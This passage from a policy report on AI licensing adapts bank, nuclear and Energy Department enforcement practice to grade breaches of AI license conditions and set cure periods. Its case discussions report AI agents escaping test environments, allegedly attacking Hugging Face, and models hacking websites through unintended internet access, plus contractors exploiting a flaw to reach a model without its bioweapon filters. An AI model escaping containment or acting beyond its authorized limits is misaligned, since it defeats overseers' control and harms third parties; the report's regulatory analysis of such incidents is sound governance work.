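| MRA | Material financial harm is reasonably foreseeable or has happened, or the bank has committed a substantive violation | Private; the bank must correct the problem |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank has not corrected, in time, an MRA about financial harm | Private and not legally binding, but a failure to honor it is strong evidence that the bank needs a formal action |
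| Cease-and-desist order | The bank has engaged in an unsafe practice, committed a substantive violation, or broken an earlier order, written agreement or condition | Public; courts can enforce it, and a breach can bring fines |
| Receivership | Several grounds, including willful violation of a final cease-and-desist order and very low capital | A receiver takes control of the bank, usually to sell it or wind it up |

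A bank does not always go through every step. The OCC generally considers a memorandum too weak for an unsafe practice or a substantive violation, so it would go straight from an MRA to an order, or seek an order immediately. In the late-filing example, the pattern would already give the OCC legal grounds for an order, but it would normally issue an MRA first.

Supervisors cannot always escalate when a bank fails to act. Examiners may not turn an observation into a matter requiring attention (MRA) just because the bank ignored it, and failure to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe practice. If the harm remains foreseeable but not likely, and the bank has broken no law, it could neglect an MRA and then a memorandum without giving the OCC clear grounds for a cease-and-desist order. An AI licensing statute could avoid this by making failure to complete a required correction a separate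 breach.

Most factors that speed up the sequence concern the bank and its managers. The OCC considers whether they are willing and able to fix the problem, and whether they have fixed earlier ones. It moves faster against large or complex banks, and may take formal action over a practice it would handle informally at a small bank. A step-by-step approach may be too slow for a bank in danger of failing. The OCC (2026) reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time.

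Even so, the ordinary process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The OCC aims to present a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination work that revealed the need for it. If the bank's board does not sign a proposed order within 30 days of receiving it, the OCC prepares formal charges. An administrative law judge hears contested cases, and the head of the OCC makes the final decision, which the bank can appeal to a federal court. The OCC can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order in cases that cannot wait that long.

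Examiners treat a bank somewhat more favorably if it finds a problem and tells the OCC before they discover it. Self-reporting does not make the violation less substantive, but examiners must label the MRA as self-identified and consider the bank's candor and repairs when they decide what else the bank must do. If the bank has already done part of the work, the MRA should cover only the rest.

Early repairs can help a bank more than the label does. Examiners consider how far the repairs reduce the chance of material harm, so a bank that acts quickly might bring an imprudent practice below the MRA threshold. A prompt and reasonable start on repairs can also make escalation unnecessary. This seems a sensible way to reward candor without excusing a serious breach just because the company confessed to it.

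### When the law removes the choice

Congress has taken away much of the regulator's discretion for two kinds of problem. One is a failure to guard against money laundering. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(s), regulators must issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank fails to establish and maintain the compliance program required by the Bank Secrecy Act, or to correct a problem with the program that regulators had already reported to the bank. The OCC's MRA manual warns examiners that an overdue correction of a Bank Secrecy Act violation could trigger this duty.

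Examiners still have to judge whether the program is adequate. Once they find that it is not, they cannot settle for a memorandum.

The other mandatory system, prompt corrective action, applies to banks with FDIC insurance and does not depend on a breach. It depends on capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. As capital falls through set levels, the restrictions become harsher:

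| Capital category | Main consequences |
|---|---|
| Adequately capitalized | Limits on deposits that the bank obtains through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Limits on growth, acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business; the bank must submit a plan to restore its capital within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Limits on senior executives' pay; the OCC must also take at least one further step, such as requiring new capital, cutting back activities or changing the management |
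| Critically undercapitalized | Receivership or conservatorship (government control of the bank) within 90 days, unless the OCC and FDIC agree on an extension or an alternative that would cost the insurance fund less |

A bank becomes eligible for receivership when its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets or less. The OCC can sometimes act before then.

Fixed triggers make it harder for a regulator to keep giving a failing bank more time, but they are only as reliable as the number they are based on. Capital falls only after a bank recognizes its losses, so a bank with hidden losses can look healthy until shortly before it fails.

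AI safety has no number comparable to capital, so the anti-money-laundering rule would be easier for an AI regulator to copy. A licensing statute could, for example, require the regulator to issue an order restricting any developer that had no working program for protecting model weights, or that had failed to fix a defect in the program after the regulator reported it. The regulator would still have to judge whether the program worked, but it would have to respond to a clear failure with an order rather than another letter.

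### The dispute over waiting for likely harm

The agencies received 36 comments on their draft. One supporter complained that a high percentage of examiners' findings concerned nonfinancial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on them. Another thought MRAs had shifted decisions from public rulemaking to private instructions to individual banks. The second complaint has some force because competitors and the public can challenge a published rule but may never learn of a private instruction.

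Critics objected that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Some proposed "reasonably foreseeable" harm as the test for an unsafe practice, and one proposed asking what would happen under plausible stress.

The agencies' main reply was that examiners can issue an MRA before a practice becomes unsafe, because the MRA test requires a lower probability. That answers much of the objection about timing for banks that respond to MRAs, but not for banks that stall.

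Critics also argued that "likely" excludes risks that are improbable but severe. If the possible loss in the earlier calculation were $1 billion instead of $100 million, a $30 million order would be worth its cost once the chance of loss passed 3%, which nobody would ordinarily call likely.

The agencies partly answer this in the rule's wording on deposit insurance. A practice is unsafe if it is likely to present a material *risk* of loss to the insurance fund, so the loss itself can be unlikely. Their example is a bank with no proper backup source of funding, which might do well in normal times but run short of cash in a crisis. They also declined to set a time limit within which harm must be likely, partly because the right period depends on how large the harm could be.

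The objection about rare and severe harm is much stronger for an AI regulator. The loss from a bank failure is mainly money, and the insurance fund can repay insured depositors, but no fund could reverse the theft of a dangerous model or an attack carried out with its help. A regulator that could suspend a license only when such harm was likely would have to tolerate some breaches that were unlikely to cause it but still far too risky to allow. The bank rule's lower threshold for riskier institutions does not solve this, because it reduces how much harm counts as material but not how likely the harm must be.

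Some commenters also argued that poor policies and procedures tend to come before financial trouble. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match their supervisory experience. They cited no data for that experience, and it is unclear why only the critics should have to prove their case. Examiners can still mention weak procedures in an observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

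In their estimates of the rule's costs, both agencies admit that it could delay the discovery of some risks, which could make problems more expensive to fix and, in extreme cases, lead to bank failures. They consider this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most serious financial risks. The OCC expects the reduction in MRAs to save banks more than $100 million. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, and Enforcement Framework* (2026), the number of new MRAs should fall significantly, though the changes will take time to reach individual examinations.

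## Deciding which breaches of AI license conditions are material

An AI regulator can tell most material breaches from technical ones by asking six questions about what the breach did, how long it lasted and who knew about it. Nobody can calculate how much risk a developer added by skipping a safety test or leaving old accounts open on a server. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, can often calculate how much a broken pump raises the risk of an accident, and bank examiners can compare a likely loss with a bank's capital.

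### Six questions about a breach

| Question | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|
| Did the breach remove a protection on which the license rested? | The NRC can suspend a license when the public no longer has adequate protection |
| Could the harm be undone? | None that treats it as a separate factor |
| Did the breach hide something from the regulator? | The NRC grades a violation partly by its effect on oversight |
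| Was it willful? | The NRC usually gives willful violations at least severity level III |
| How long did it last? | The OCC counts duration when it decides whether a violation is substantive |
| Does it cast doubt on the licensee's controls? | The NRC can suspend a license when a failure of controls raises such doubt |

Five of these questions are adapted from existing practice. The question about reversibility is added for AI, where a permanent loss can have no visible effect when it happens. For example, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and the service running.

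A license depends on a protection if the regulator would have refused or narrowed the license without it. A filter that stops a model from helping to make biological weapons would qualify, but a rule about the format of a report would not. The regulator could avoid many disputes by listing these protections when it grants the license.

Counting the yes answers would be a poor way to combine them. A manager who hides a serious incident for a day and a company that mislabels its log files for two years could both score three out of six. It would be better to treat a breach as material if at least one of these is true:

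- It removed a key protection for long enough that someone could realistically have caused serious harm that nobody can undo.
- It kept something from the regulator that would probably have changed a decision.
- Someone with authority over the condition broke it willfully.
- It shows that the regulator can no longer rely on the licensee's controls to catch the next breach.

If the harm is reversible, the loss of a protection is material only if it lasted long enough to do serious damage. If a model helps scammers write convincing messages for an afternoon, the developer can fix the problem, but after three months there may be thousands of victims, few of whom will get their money back.

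How long a protection can be down before the breach becomes material depends on the protection. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and sit on a server that can send 10 gigabits per second. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes, so an hour of exposure to the internet is too long. An hour without a biological misuse filter is less dangerous, because an attacker probably needs many conversations and has to notice the gap first.

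The regulator should judge a breach by the harm it could have caused, because it is only luck if no thief exploits a security lapse. Even a material breach does not always call for suspension, and a fine or a restriction on one model may be enough.

### Three levels for security breaches

The US Department of Energy has a grading system for contractors that handle nuclear secrets and other classified information. It suits security conditions well because a stolen secret is as hard to recover as stolen model weights. The department defines the levels in words because there are no failure rates for careless employees.

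| Level | Energy Department's definition | Base fine, as a share of the daily maximum | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Actual harm to national security, or a high potential for it | 100% | Anyone on the internet can reach the weights of the developer's most capable model |
| II | Significant carelessness that could lead to such harm if uncorrected | 50% | A hundred employees who do not need the weights can copy them, but an alarm would stop a large transfer |
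| III | Less serious, but could lead to a more serious concern if uncorrected | 10% | The access log omits one team's logins for a week, though a second system recorded them |

The department records and tracks isolated minor violations without sending a formal notice. It normally proposes fines for level I and II violations, but for level III only when the contractor had a similar violation before and did not fix it effectively. An AI regulator could likewise treat level I and II breaches as material and level III breaches as technical.

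The earlier example of 40 former contractors who could still copy a model's weights falls between levels I and II. If complete logs showed that none of them had logged in, level II would be reasonable. But two weeks of logs are missing, so the developer cannot rule out theft, and level I seems the safer grade.

Several of the department's other rules would also suit AI companies. For example, the department may raise the level if a senior manager was involved, but it will not lower the level because managers were not involved, since that would reward managers for staying away from security. Without this rule, an AI company could protect itself by keeping its executives out of release decisions.

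The department will also cite a contractor for failing to report something that it should have known about, while the NRC normally requires actual knowledge. The department's rule is better for AI because a developer can choose how closely to monitor its own models and might prefer not to find out about reportable problems.

A contractor that lacks the money to comply can request an exemption. If the department refuses, the contractor has to change, reduce or stop the activity it cannot carry out lawfully. Under the same rule, an AI developer that could not afford to log access to a huge training cluster would have to use a smaller one.

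### Paired breaches

The same questions give different answers for breaches that look alike on paper:

| Condition | Technical breach | Material breach | Deciding difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The access log has a two-hour gap, which another record fills | Former contractors can copy the model's weights for six weeks | Whether someone could have taken the weights unseen |
| Evaluation | The developer runs every test before release but files the report three days late | The developer releases a new model without testing whether it helps to make biological weapons | Whether anyone knew what the model could do |
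| Deployment | A faulty update turns off a filter for 40 minutes; an alarm catches it and the logs survive | A company with a license to serve 50 vetted security firms opens the model to all its customers | How long the gap lasted, and whether the company chose it |
| Reporting | A routine quarterly summary arrives a week late and contains nothing new | Managers describe a model's escape from its test environment as a software fault and do not report it | Whether the regulator would have acted on the truth |

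Each technical breach in the table could become material if one fact changed. A three-day delay in reporting matters a great deal if the report shows that a model already on sale can design a pathogen. The regulator should therefore grade a late report by its contents, as the Energy Department does.

Some of the material breaches could also turn out to be minor. If the company with 50 permitted customers added one more security firm that would have passed the same vetting, it would have broken the condition but created no new danger. Skipping a test on a lightly edited model is harder to excuse. A small amount of extra training can sometimes undo a model's safeguards, so the developer would need evidence that its edit could not have done so.

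California's SB 53 already separates routine reports from urgent ones. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, according to the National Law Review. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the maximum fine is the same for missing any of these deadlines, and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* contains no scale for courts to use in judging severity.

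### Late and weak evaluations

No frontier licenses are in force, so the closest evidence comes from companies that broke their own safety policies, or that critics accuse of doing so. Most of these policies began as voluntary promises, but in California a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework.

Anthropic (2023) calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes a log of changes to it. In October 2024 the company reported four ways in which it had fallen short during the policy's first year:

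- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale.

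Anthropic said that all four breaches it had found in its own compliance posed minimal risk. It explained that the extra three days had allowed better tests, and it changed the policy to allow six months between rounds of testing.

The three-day delay is a clear example of a technical breach. The weak testing techniques are more worrying because a poor test can be almost as bad as a skipped one. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will probably make it look harmless, while ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of producing at least one success. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had missed much, and it disclosed their limits in an internal report. A regulator would want to repeat the tests before accepting that judgment.

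A license would also have to stop a licensee from curing a breach by relaxing the rule it broke. Anthropic was free to change its own deadline from three months to six, and the longer deadline may well be more sensible. Under a license, the company would have to ask the regulator to approve that change.

A later dispute was over what counts as public deployment. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. It published one for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but some partner companies had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this earlier access was also a public deployment. Anthropic had described it as a limited research access program,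 which suggests that it was not. The post says the lapse mattered little except as a sign that the company could not follow a checklist.

That would be a fair reason to examine the company's release process, but not enough to call the breach material, because the rule was ambiguous and Anthropic did publish the analysis.

Google and xAI were late with safety documents in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google had called the first release experimental, which would be a weak defense under a license because the public was already using the model. But the delay would be a technical breach if Google had finished the tests before the release. xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August. By then it had released Grok 4, so no one could check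 that launch against final rules.

### OpenAI and the meaning of its own framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

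OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", which casts some doubt on the company's defense, although a task can run for hours without requiring the autonomy that OpenAI had in mind.

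OpenAI does well on concealment because it published its interpretation with the model, so anyone could challenge it. Willfulness is harder to judge, because a company can adopt a convenient reading in good faith. The case depends mainly on whether the missing safeguards were a protection the release depended on. If they were, and the model did have the autonomy in question, the breach was material. A licensee that finds a condition ambiguous should ask the regulator before the release, when waiting for an answer would delay it by a few days at most.

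The Midas Project made a broader accusation in September. OpenAI had published a new framework in May to meet its legal duties. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and defines three risk tiers for each except harmful manipulation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess the models. Under that framework, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating.

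This allegation contains two different breaches. The missing cyber tier looks like a technical breach, because OpenAI had tested the same danger and published a severe rating under another name. The missing assessment of loss of control could be material, because there may have been no equivalent test. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover that risk. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

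OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some room to argue that it complied. It promises tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also commits OpenAI to estimating how severe and how likely loss-of-control harm is. A regulator could request the loss-of-control assessment that OpenAI completed before each release. The response would show whether OpenAI skipped a test or, at worst, only failed to publish the assessments.

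### Eleven months without a filter

The hardest case for a lenient regulator involves a company that reported itself and apparently caused no harm. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers.

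Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message people sent during the period. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clear misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

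Even if that conclusion is right, the breach would be material under a license. The filters were a central protection, nobody could undo a successful attack, and eleven months was long enough for someone to get hired and try one. The breach also raises doubts about Anthropic's other controls. The company said it now thought other unknown problems of this kind were more likely. Its February risk report, published while the gap was open, did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

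Nothing in this account suggests that the breach was willful. Anthropic looked for the damage and published what it found, and no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A regulator should consider this when choosing its response. An independent inspection of the company's other filters would address the main doubt, while suspending a service whose filters now work would do little for safety.

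Anthropic disclosed a smaller incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, which they used outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April. Its own monitoring had missed the intrusion for weeks, which is a further reason to inspect the controls.

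### Losses of control and missing answers

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on November 15 that the state was suing OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the site for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state still has to prove these allegations. The complaint's front page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

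If the allegations are true, the Hugging Face attack would be material on almost every question. The rest of the complaint is more useful for learning how to grade breaches. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach, and others may have been as serious as the July attack. The state says it cannot tell how serious they were, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

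Withholding those details would be a separate and material breach of a reporting condition. Without them, a regulator can't grade any of the 80 incidents, and a company should not get the benefit of the doubt on facts only it has.

Anthropic has faced a milder version of the same complaint. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's disclosures. Representative Greg Casar asked the company about security incidents it had disclosed in July. It replied on August 24, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits. An incomplete answer to a congressman's letter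 breaks no rule, because the letter is not a subpoena. Under a license, the regulator would need the power to demand a complete answer.

### Severity without an agreed measure

The main objection to this test is that its six questions rely on words such as "serious" and "realistically" rather than on a numerical measure like core damage frequency or bank capital. Two regulators could apply the test and reach opposite results, and a hostile regulator could reach any result it wanted. The Energy Department's system shows that an agency can work with verbal levels, but not that its officials grade consistently. Two partial substitutes for a numerical measure already exist in AI.

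A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. Its third tier covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

A regulator needs to know both how dangerous the model is and how serious the breach is, but a threshold measures only the first. A two-hour gap in the access log is more concerning for a third-tier model than for a first-tier one. Bank regulators similarly treat smaller losses as material at riskier banks.

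It can be hard to decide which tier a model is in. OpenAI's second cyber tier covers models that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and the third includes models that can carry out novel attacks on "hardened" ones. Two security experts could easily disagree about where a well-run hospital network belongs. OpenAI says that some of its tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not prove that it has, so its decision also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

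Both companies have sometimes dealt with this by erring on the side of caution. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold. A regulator could likewise require developers to treat a model as belonging to the higher tier when its tier is in doubt.

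Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which it said would better track the danger. It now says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. If severity depended on company thresholds, a breach in June could get a lower grade than the same breach in April. The license should fix the definitions and let only the regulator change them.

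The other substitute is the legal definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's framework all use roughly the same figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is unusually close agreement for AI policy. A regulator could count a missing protection among the most important if it was meant to prevent an incident of that size.

But the definition quantifies only the harm, and breaches differ mostly in how likely they make that harm. OpenAI's version covers "foreseeable and material risks", which uses "material", the word the regulator was trying to define. It also gives little guidance on a breach that could kill 20 people.

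Competent reviewers already disagree about likelihood when they have the same evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to some confidential material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR objected to the reasoning, partly because it overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. It had no complaint about how Anthropic had presented the available evidence.

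Anthropic's August report led to a similar argument. The company gave a low rating to the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims, several of which use phrases such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". Senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating from very low. Thezvi leaned toward "medium" and pointed out that nobody has strictly defined any of these ratings.

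Suppose two reviewers grade Anthropic's eleven months without filters. One stresses that the search found no clear misuse and puts the chance that the gap contributed to a catastrophe at one in a million. The other doubts that a search by an AI model would recognize a careful attacker and puts the chance at one in a thousand. A thousandfold difference in risk could separate green from red in the NRC's color system.

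Yet these reviewers would agree on much of what the six questions cover. Both know that the filters were off for eleven months, that the logging was off too, that an attack would be irreversible, and that Anthropic expects to find more gaps. They could call the breach material based on the state of the controls alone, without settling the probability. Their disagreement would decide the result in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the developer disclosed its reasoning, the controls worked as designed, and the only question is how much a missing safeguard mattered.

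For those cases, the regulator could have two people grade the breach separately and write down their reasons before comparing them. If they still disagree, it could use the more severe grade to decide whether to restrict the model temporarily, and the milder one to decide on a punishment. A temporary restriction is easy to lift if the fears prove wrong, and it seems unfair to punish a company for a danger that one of the regulator's two reviewers does not see.

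## Setting the length and terms of a cure period

A cure period has to be long enough to fix the breach and short enough that serious harm is unlikely in the meantime. For some AI breaches, no single length meets both requirements. Testing a model for biological risks might take three weeks, which may be too long to leave an untested model on sale. The regulator can usually solve this by first restricting the affected part of the service, then allowing a realistic time for the work.

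In a hypothetical case, a developer updates a model on October 3, and the update stops its biological misuse filter from checking files that customers attach to their messages. The filter still checks typed text. The developer notices the problem on October 4, switches attachments off and tells the regulator.

### What a cure notice should contain

US government contracting uses a very short cure period. In the long-standing form of the cure notice under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the contracting officer names the failure that endangers the contract and gives the contractor 10 days from receipt to fix it, or longer if the work needs it. The officer also warns that the government may otherwise terminate the contract for default. A contractor that has already missed its delivery date has no right to this notice. If the delivery date is less than 10 days away, the officer should not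 send one, because the contractor would not realistically have time to cure.

A failure, a deadline and a threat are enough for a buyer, who can inspect the goods and refuse to pay for bad ones. A safety regulator also has to protect the public during the wait, and it can't judge a repaired filter by looking at it. Its notice needs seven parts:

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition broken | The filter must screen everything a customer sends to the model |
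| Facts | From October 3 to October 4, the filter did not check attached files |
| Required result | The filter checks attachments and blocks prohibited requests in them at least as reliably as in the licensing tests |
| Deadline | October 19 |
| Interim safeguards | Attachments stay off for all customers, and the developer keeps all logs |
| Proof of correction | Test results, an explanation of the cause, and access for the regulator's own testers |
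| Consequence of failure | The regulator may start proceedings to suspend the license for this model |

The OCC's rules for MRAs offer some help with the wording. Each MRA covers one concern. Examiners may not use vague or overbroad language, or phrases such as "we recommend" that make a correction sound optional. They state what the bank must achieve but do not prescribe in detail how. An AI regulator has even more reason to leave the method open, since the developer's engineers will know their own systems better. An order to "improve the filter" would be too vague to enforce, but if the regulator ordered the developer to "retrain the filter on these 10,000 examples", the developer could comply and still have a filter that misses attachments.

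The OCC also requires each MRA to state the root cause or require the bank to find it. If the developer's update process never tests attachments, repairing this filter will not stop the next update from breaking it again. An MRA must also name the person responsible for the correction, and an AI regulator's notice should do the same. Naming someone helps get the work done and makes it easier to show later that someone knew about the deadline and ignored it.

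The OCC's enforcement manual also limits formal orders to the requirements necessary to fix the deficiency. The same limit in an AI statute would keep a regulator from using a cure notice to obtain unrelated favors, such as the computing power for government research that Anthropic promised in June 2026.

### Breaches that nobody can cure

Some violations cannot be corrected. The OCC's example is a loan to a bank insider made without the advance approval that Regulation O requires for some of these loans. A later vote cannot correct this, but the examiner must still report the violation and note that the bank cannot correct it.

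Taken literally, this reasoning would make every late report incurable, because the deadline has already passed. A more useful test is whether the licensee can restore what the condition protected. A late report normally passes this test, because the regulator gets the information it needed. The theft of model weights fails it. Wrongly publishing a model for anyone to download also fails, because users keep their copies whatever the developer does next.

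An incurable breach can still be trivial. For example, a developer might add a customer without getting the required prior approval. It cannot cure that breach, because approval can no longer come first, but the breach does no damage if the regulator would have approved the customer anyway.

Many breaches can be only partly cured. The developer in the example can repair its filter, but if a customer extracted instructions for a weapon on October 3, repairing the filter will not undo that. The notice should therefore set a deadline for the repair and separately order the developer to find out what happened while the filter was off.

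Banks call this second task a lookback, a review of old records for further violations or errors. The OCC allows examiners to require one only in limited circumstances, such as a suspected pattern of violations or substantial harm to consumers, partly because manual reviews are expensive. Examiners can insist on an independent consultant if they doubt that managers can do the review or if the bank has tried to conceal the problem. An AI regulator should order lookbacks more readily, because a developer can have a model search millions of conversations, as Anthropic did after its contractor platforms ran without filters. The results may change the grade of the breach.

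If the harm is mainly irreversible, a cure period should not protect the licensee from a sanction. A company that changes its passwords after its model weights are stolen can prevent another theft, but it can't undo the first. The regulator should set a deadline for these fixes, but meeting it should only spare the company a further penalty. Anthropic's proposed 30-day right to cure makes no exception for irreversible harm.

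### Time limits written into reactor licenses

Nuclear reactor licenses set the time to cure many equipment faults in advance. Each license includes technical specifications, which list the equipment needed for safe operation and how long the plant may run without it. Under the NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.36, if equipment falls below the required level, the operator must shut the reactor down or take the remedial action that the specifications permit.

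The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a 2018 template for approving changes to these limits, contains a typical entry. When one subsystem of a safety system stops working, the operator has seven days to restore it. If the operator fails, it must shut the reactor down within 6 hours of that deadline and bring it to a cold shutdown within 36. If it repairs the subsystem before the shutdown is complete, it can call off the shutdown.

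An operator that makes the repair on day five has complied with its license, and it did not have to wait for an inspector to find the fault, grade it and write a letter. The operator and the NRC settled whether a shutdown would be proportionate when they agreed on the license, so nobody has to argue about it on day seven. The fixed limits came from operating experience, engineering judgment and some insights from risk studies, so a regulator can use this method before it can calculate risk precisely.

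When one of two subsystems breaks, the operator gets seven days to fix it because the other can still do the job. If both break, the operator has to shut down or follow a separate, usually stricter entry.

An AI license could work the same way. If a second filter reads the model's answers before customers see them, the license might allow seven days to repair the attachment filter. If the second filter is also down, the license would require the developer to turn attachments off at once. Such entries work best for controls that are plainly either working or not, like access logs, alarms on large data transfers, and a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights. They would work poorly for a duty to evaluate a model "adequately", because the two sides could disagree about whether the cure period had started.

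Writing the restriction into the license may also avoid the warning that section 558(c) requires before an agency starts proceedings to suspend any part of a license. If the license never allowed attachments to run without a filter, turning them off probably doesn't suspend any part of it.

### Calculating the time from the risk

Some reactor operators may calculate a longer time limit, called a risk-informed completion time, from the risk of the particular fault. NRC staff approved the basic method in 2007. In 2016 they suspended approval of one set of rules for using it because of concerns about those rules, and in 2018 they accepted a revised set.

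The arithmetic is simple. As EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), a set of slides from the power industry's research institute, sets out, the added probability of core damage is the added frequency multiplied by time. Solving for time gives:

Allowed time = permitted added risk ÷ added risk per year, up to a cap

The NRC template permits an added risk of 1 in 100,000 (10^-5) for each use of the method and caps the allowed time at 30 days. Suppose a broken pump adds 2 in 10,000 per year to the chance of core damage. The allowed time is 10^-5 ÷ (2 × 10^-4), or 0.05 years, which is about 18 days. If the pump added only 5 in 100,000 per year, the formula would give 73 days, and the cap would reduce this to 30.

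A second limit covers a large release of radiation early in an accident, before people nearby can get away. It permits an added risk of 1 in a million, a tenth of what the first limit permits. If the same pump adds 4 in 100,000 per year to the chance of such a release, this limit gives the operator 0.025 years, or about nine days. The operator must use the shorter of the times allowed by the two limits. The template is eight years old, but NRC inspection guidance from April 2026 still measures maintenance risk by the added probability of core damage, taking into account how long the plant was in the higher-risk state.

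Several rules keep operators from treating the 18 days as free time:

- If the repair will use more than a tenth of the permitted risk, the operator must take protective steps, such as postponing other risky work. In the first example, that means any repair longer than about 1.8 days.
- If something else breaks, the operator has at most 12 hours to recalculate. Suppose a second fault on day 10 raises the added risk to 5 in 10,000 per year. The plant has already used about 55% of its allowance, and the rest will last 3.3 more days.
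- Until the operator knows whether the same fault could affect the backup, it must either count the extra risk or take extra steps to protect the backup.
- All the extensions together must add less than 1 in 100,000 per year to the plant's core damage frequency. A plant that used one full allowance every year would be at that limit.
- An operator may not choose to enter a state in which the core damage frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 per year, however briefly.

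The rule about shared faults would be especially useful for AI because one wrong setting can disable several controls, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### The same formula with AI numbers

Imagine that a statute let each breach add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, and that an analyst thought unscreened attachments added 2 in 10,000 per year. The developer could then leave attachments on for 18 days while it repaired the filter. Both numbers are invented, and the second is one that nobody could defend. If the analyst might be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the answer could be almost anything:

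| Added risk per year | Allowed time |
|---|---|
| 2 in 1 million | 5 years, cut to 30 days by the cap |
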